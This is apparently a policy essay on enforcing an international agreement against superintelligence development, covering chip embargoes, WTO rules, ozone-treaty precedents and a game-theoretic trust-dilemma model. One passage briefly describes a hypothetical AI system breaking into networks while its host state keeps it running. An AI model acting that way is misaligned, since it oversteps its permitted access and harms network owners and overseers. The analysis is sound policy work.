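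The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets to protect sea turtles, and in 1998 it lost a case over Article XX's rule against arbitrary discrimination. The Appellate Body objected, among other things, that American officials insisted on essentially the same rules as their own. It accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had recognised comparably effective foreign programmes and made serious efforts to negotiate.

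Article VI of the draft agreement applies the same presumption to a non-member with no large data centres as to one that is racing to build superintelligence. A provision modelled on paragraph 8 of the ozone treaty could improve the agreement by letting non-members buy the same chips as members if they accept the same limits and inspections.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would also be hard to enforce. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but it can't tell whether an engineer designed the refrigerator with help from an uncertified AI system. In 1993, the ozone treaty's members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. An AI ban would be easier to enforce if it covered only AI services and products that contain the uncertified system.

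Members could also ask the WTO for permission in advance. Participants in the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, do not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. In 2003 the WTO granted a waiver for these bans. An AI waiver would need the support of three-quarters of WTO members, and a coalition led by the United States and China would have a better chance of getting it than either country alone. The Security Council would also be more likely to order an embargo if both countries supported it, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

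### Would outsiders make their own chips?

An embargo, like the American controls on China, could push states outside the coalition to make their own chips, which might permanently end the coalition's influence over them. O'Keefe accepts that the plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the coalition.

Scher and colleagues propose including China in the agreement. With both leading powers inside, the remaining outsiders would mostly be countries that have no advanced chip industry and could not buy the machines to start one. The proposal fails if China refuses to join, because it could then sell its own chips to outsiders.

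To deal with a similar problem, the ozone treaty let rich countries produce up to 15 percent more than their normal limits to meet the basic needs of its poorer members, so that those members had less reason to build their own factories. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee a supply of monitored chips to any country that joined. This would not stop a government that wanted unmonitored chips, but the government could no longer claim that it had no other way to run hospitals or banks with AI.

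Better software may be a bigger problem for an embargo than new factories. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a country with 10,000 chips at the start of an embargo could do what would originally have taken 270,000. Partly for this reason, their draft also restricts research, but those restrictions would not bind non-members.

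### Who keeps the lead?

Chip restrictions may also keep today's leading powers in the lead, so outsiders would have good reason to ask whether a supplier was worried about safety or competition. The think tank CNAS (2025), for instance, recommends that the United States help the UAE and Saudi Arabia develop secure data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. That may be sensible American policy, but it would be hard to persuade countries to accept a safety agreement that held them back in the same way.

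This objection is stronger against O'Keefe's plan than against the draft agreement. Under the plan, the leading countries would regulate their own companies but could keep developing the most advanced AI. The draft would bind the United States and China to the same training limit as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Even so, members could keep using the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, most of which come from a few countries. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and only the Council could amend the agreement.

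O'Keefe's main reply is to share the benefits, for example through cheap access to advanced models, reserved computing power or cash. Experience with CFCs suggests that large developing countries would take such offers seriously. O'Keefe also warns that a country could take the shared chips and model weights and then leave. Remote access is safer because the supplier can end it the same day, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Cash or help training local engineers would give poorer members something they could keep.

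### Is strong enforcement necessary?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an agreement on superintelligence would need much enforcement. They argue that a race would carry such high risks of war, loss of control or concentration of power at home that a well-informed government would prefer not to race as long as it believed its rivals were holding back too. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

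Their numerical example shows how little trust might be enough. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to reverse these last two numbers, but the argument works only with the order given here.) Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11 percent, so even unreliable inspections could sustain the agreement.

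The result depends heavily on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. If it valued that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it valued that at 12, it would race however much it trusted its rival, unless it were penalized. A chip embargo that reduced its payoff from racing by more than 2 would make it prefer to hold back again, if it trusted its rival enough.

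Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the danger. The host state in the running example knows that its system is breaking into networks and still considers it worth keeping. Katzke and Futerman also limit their argument to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart.

Scher and colleagues want enforcement mainly against governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. The United States and China might refrain from building it because they fear each other and the technology. A smaller state that did not share that fear would be a more likely target for a chip embargo.
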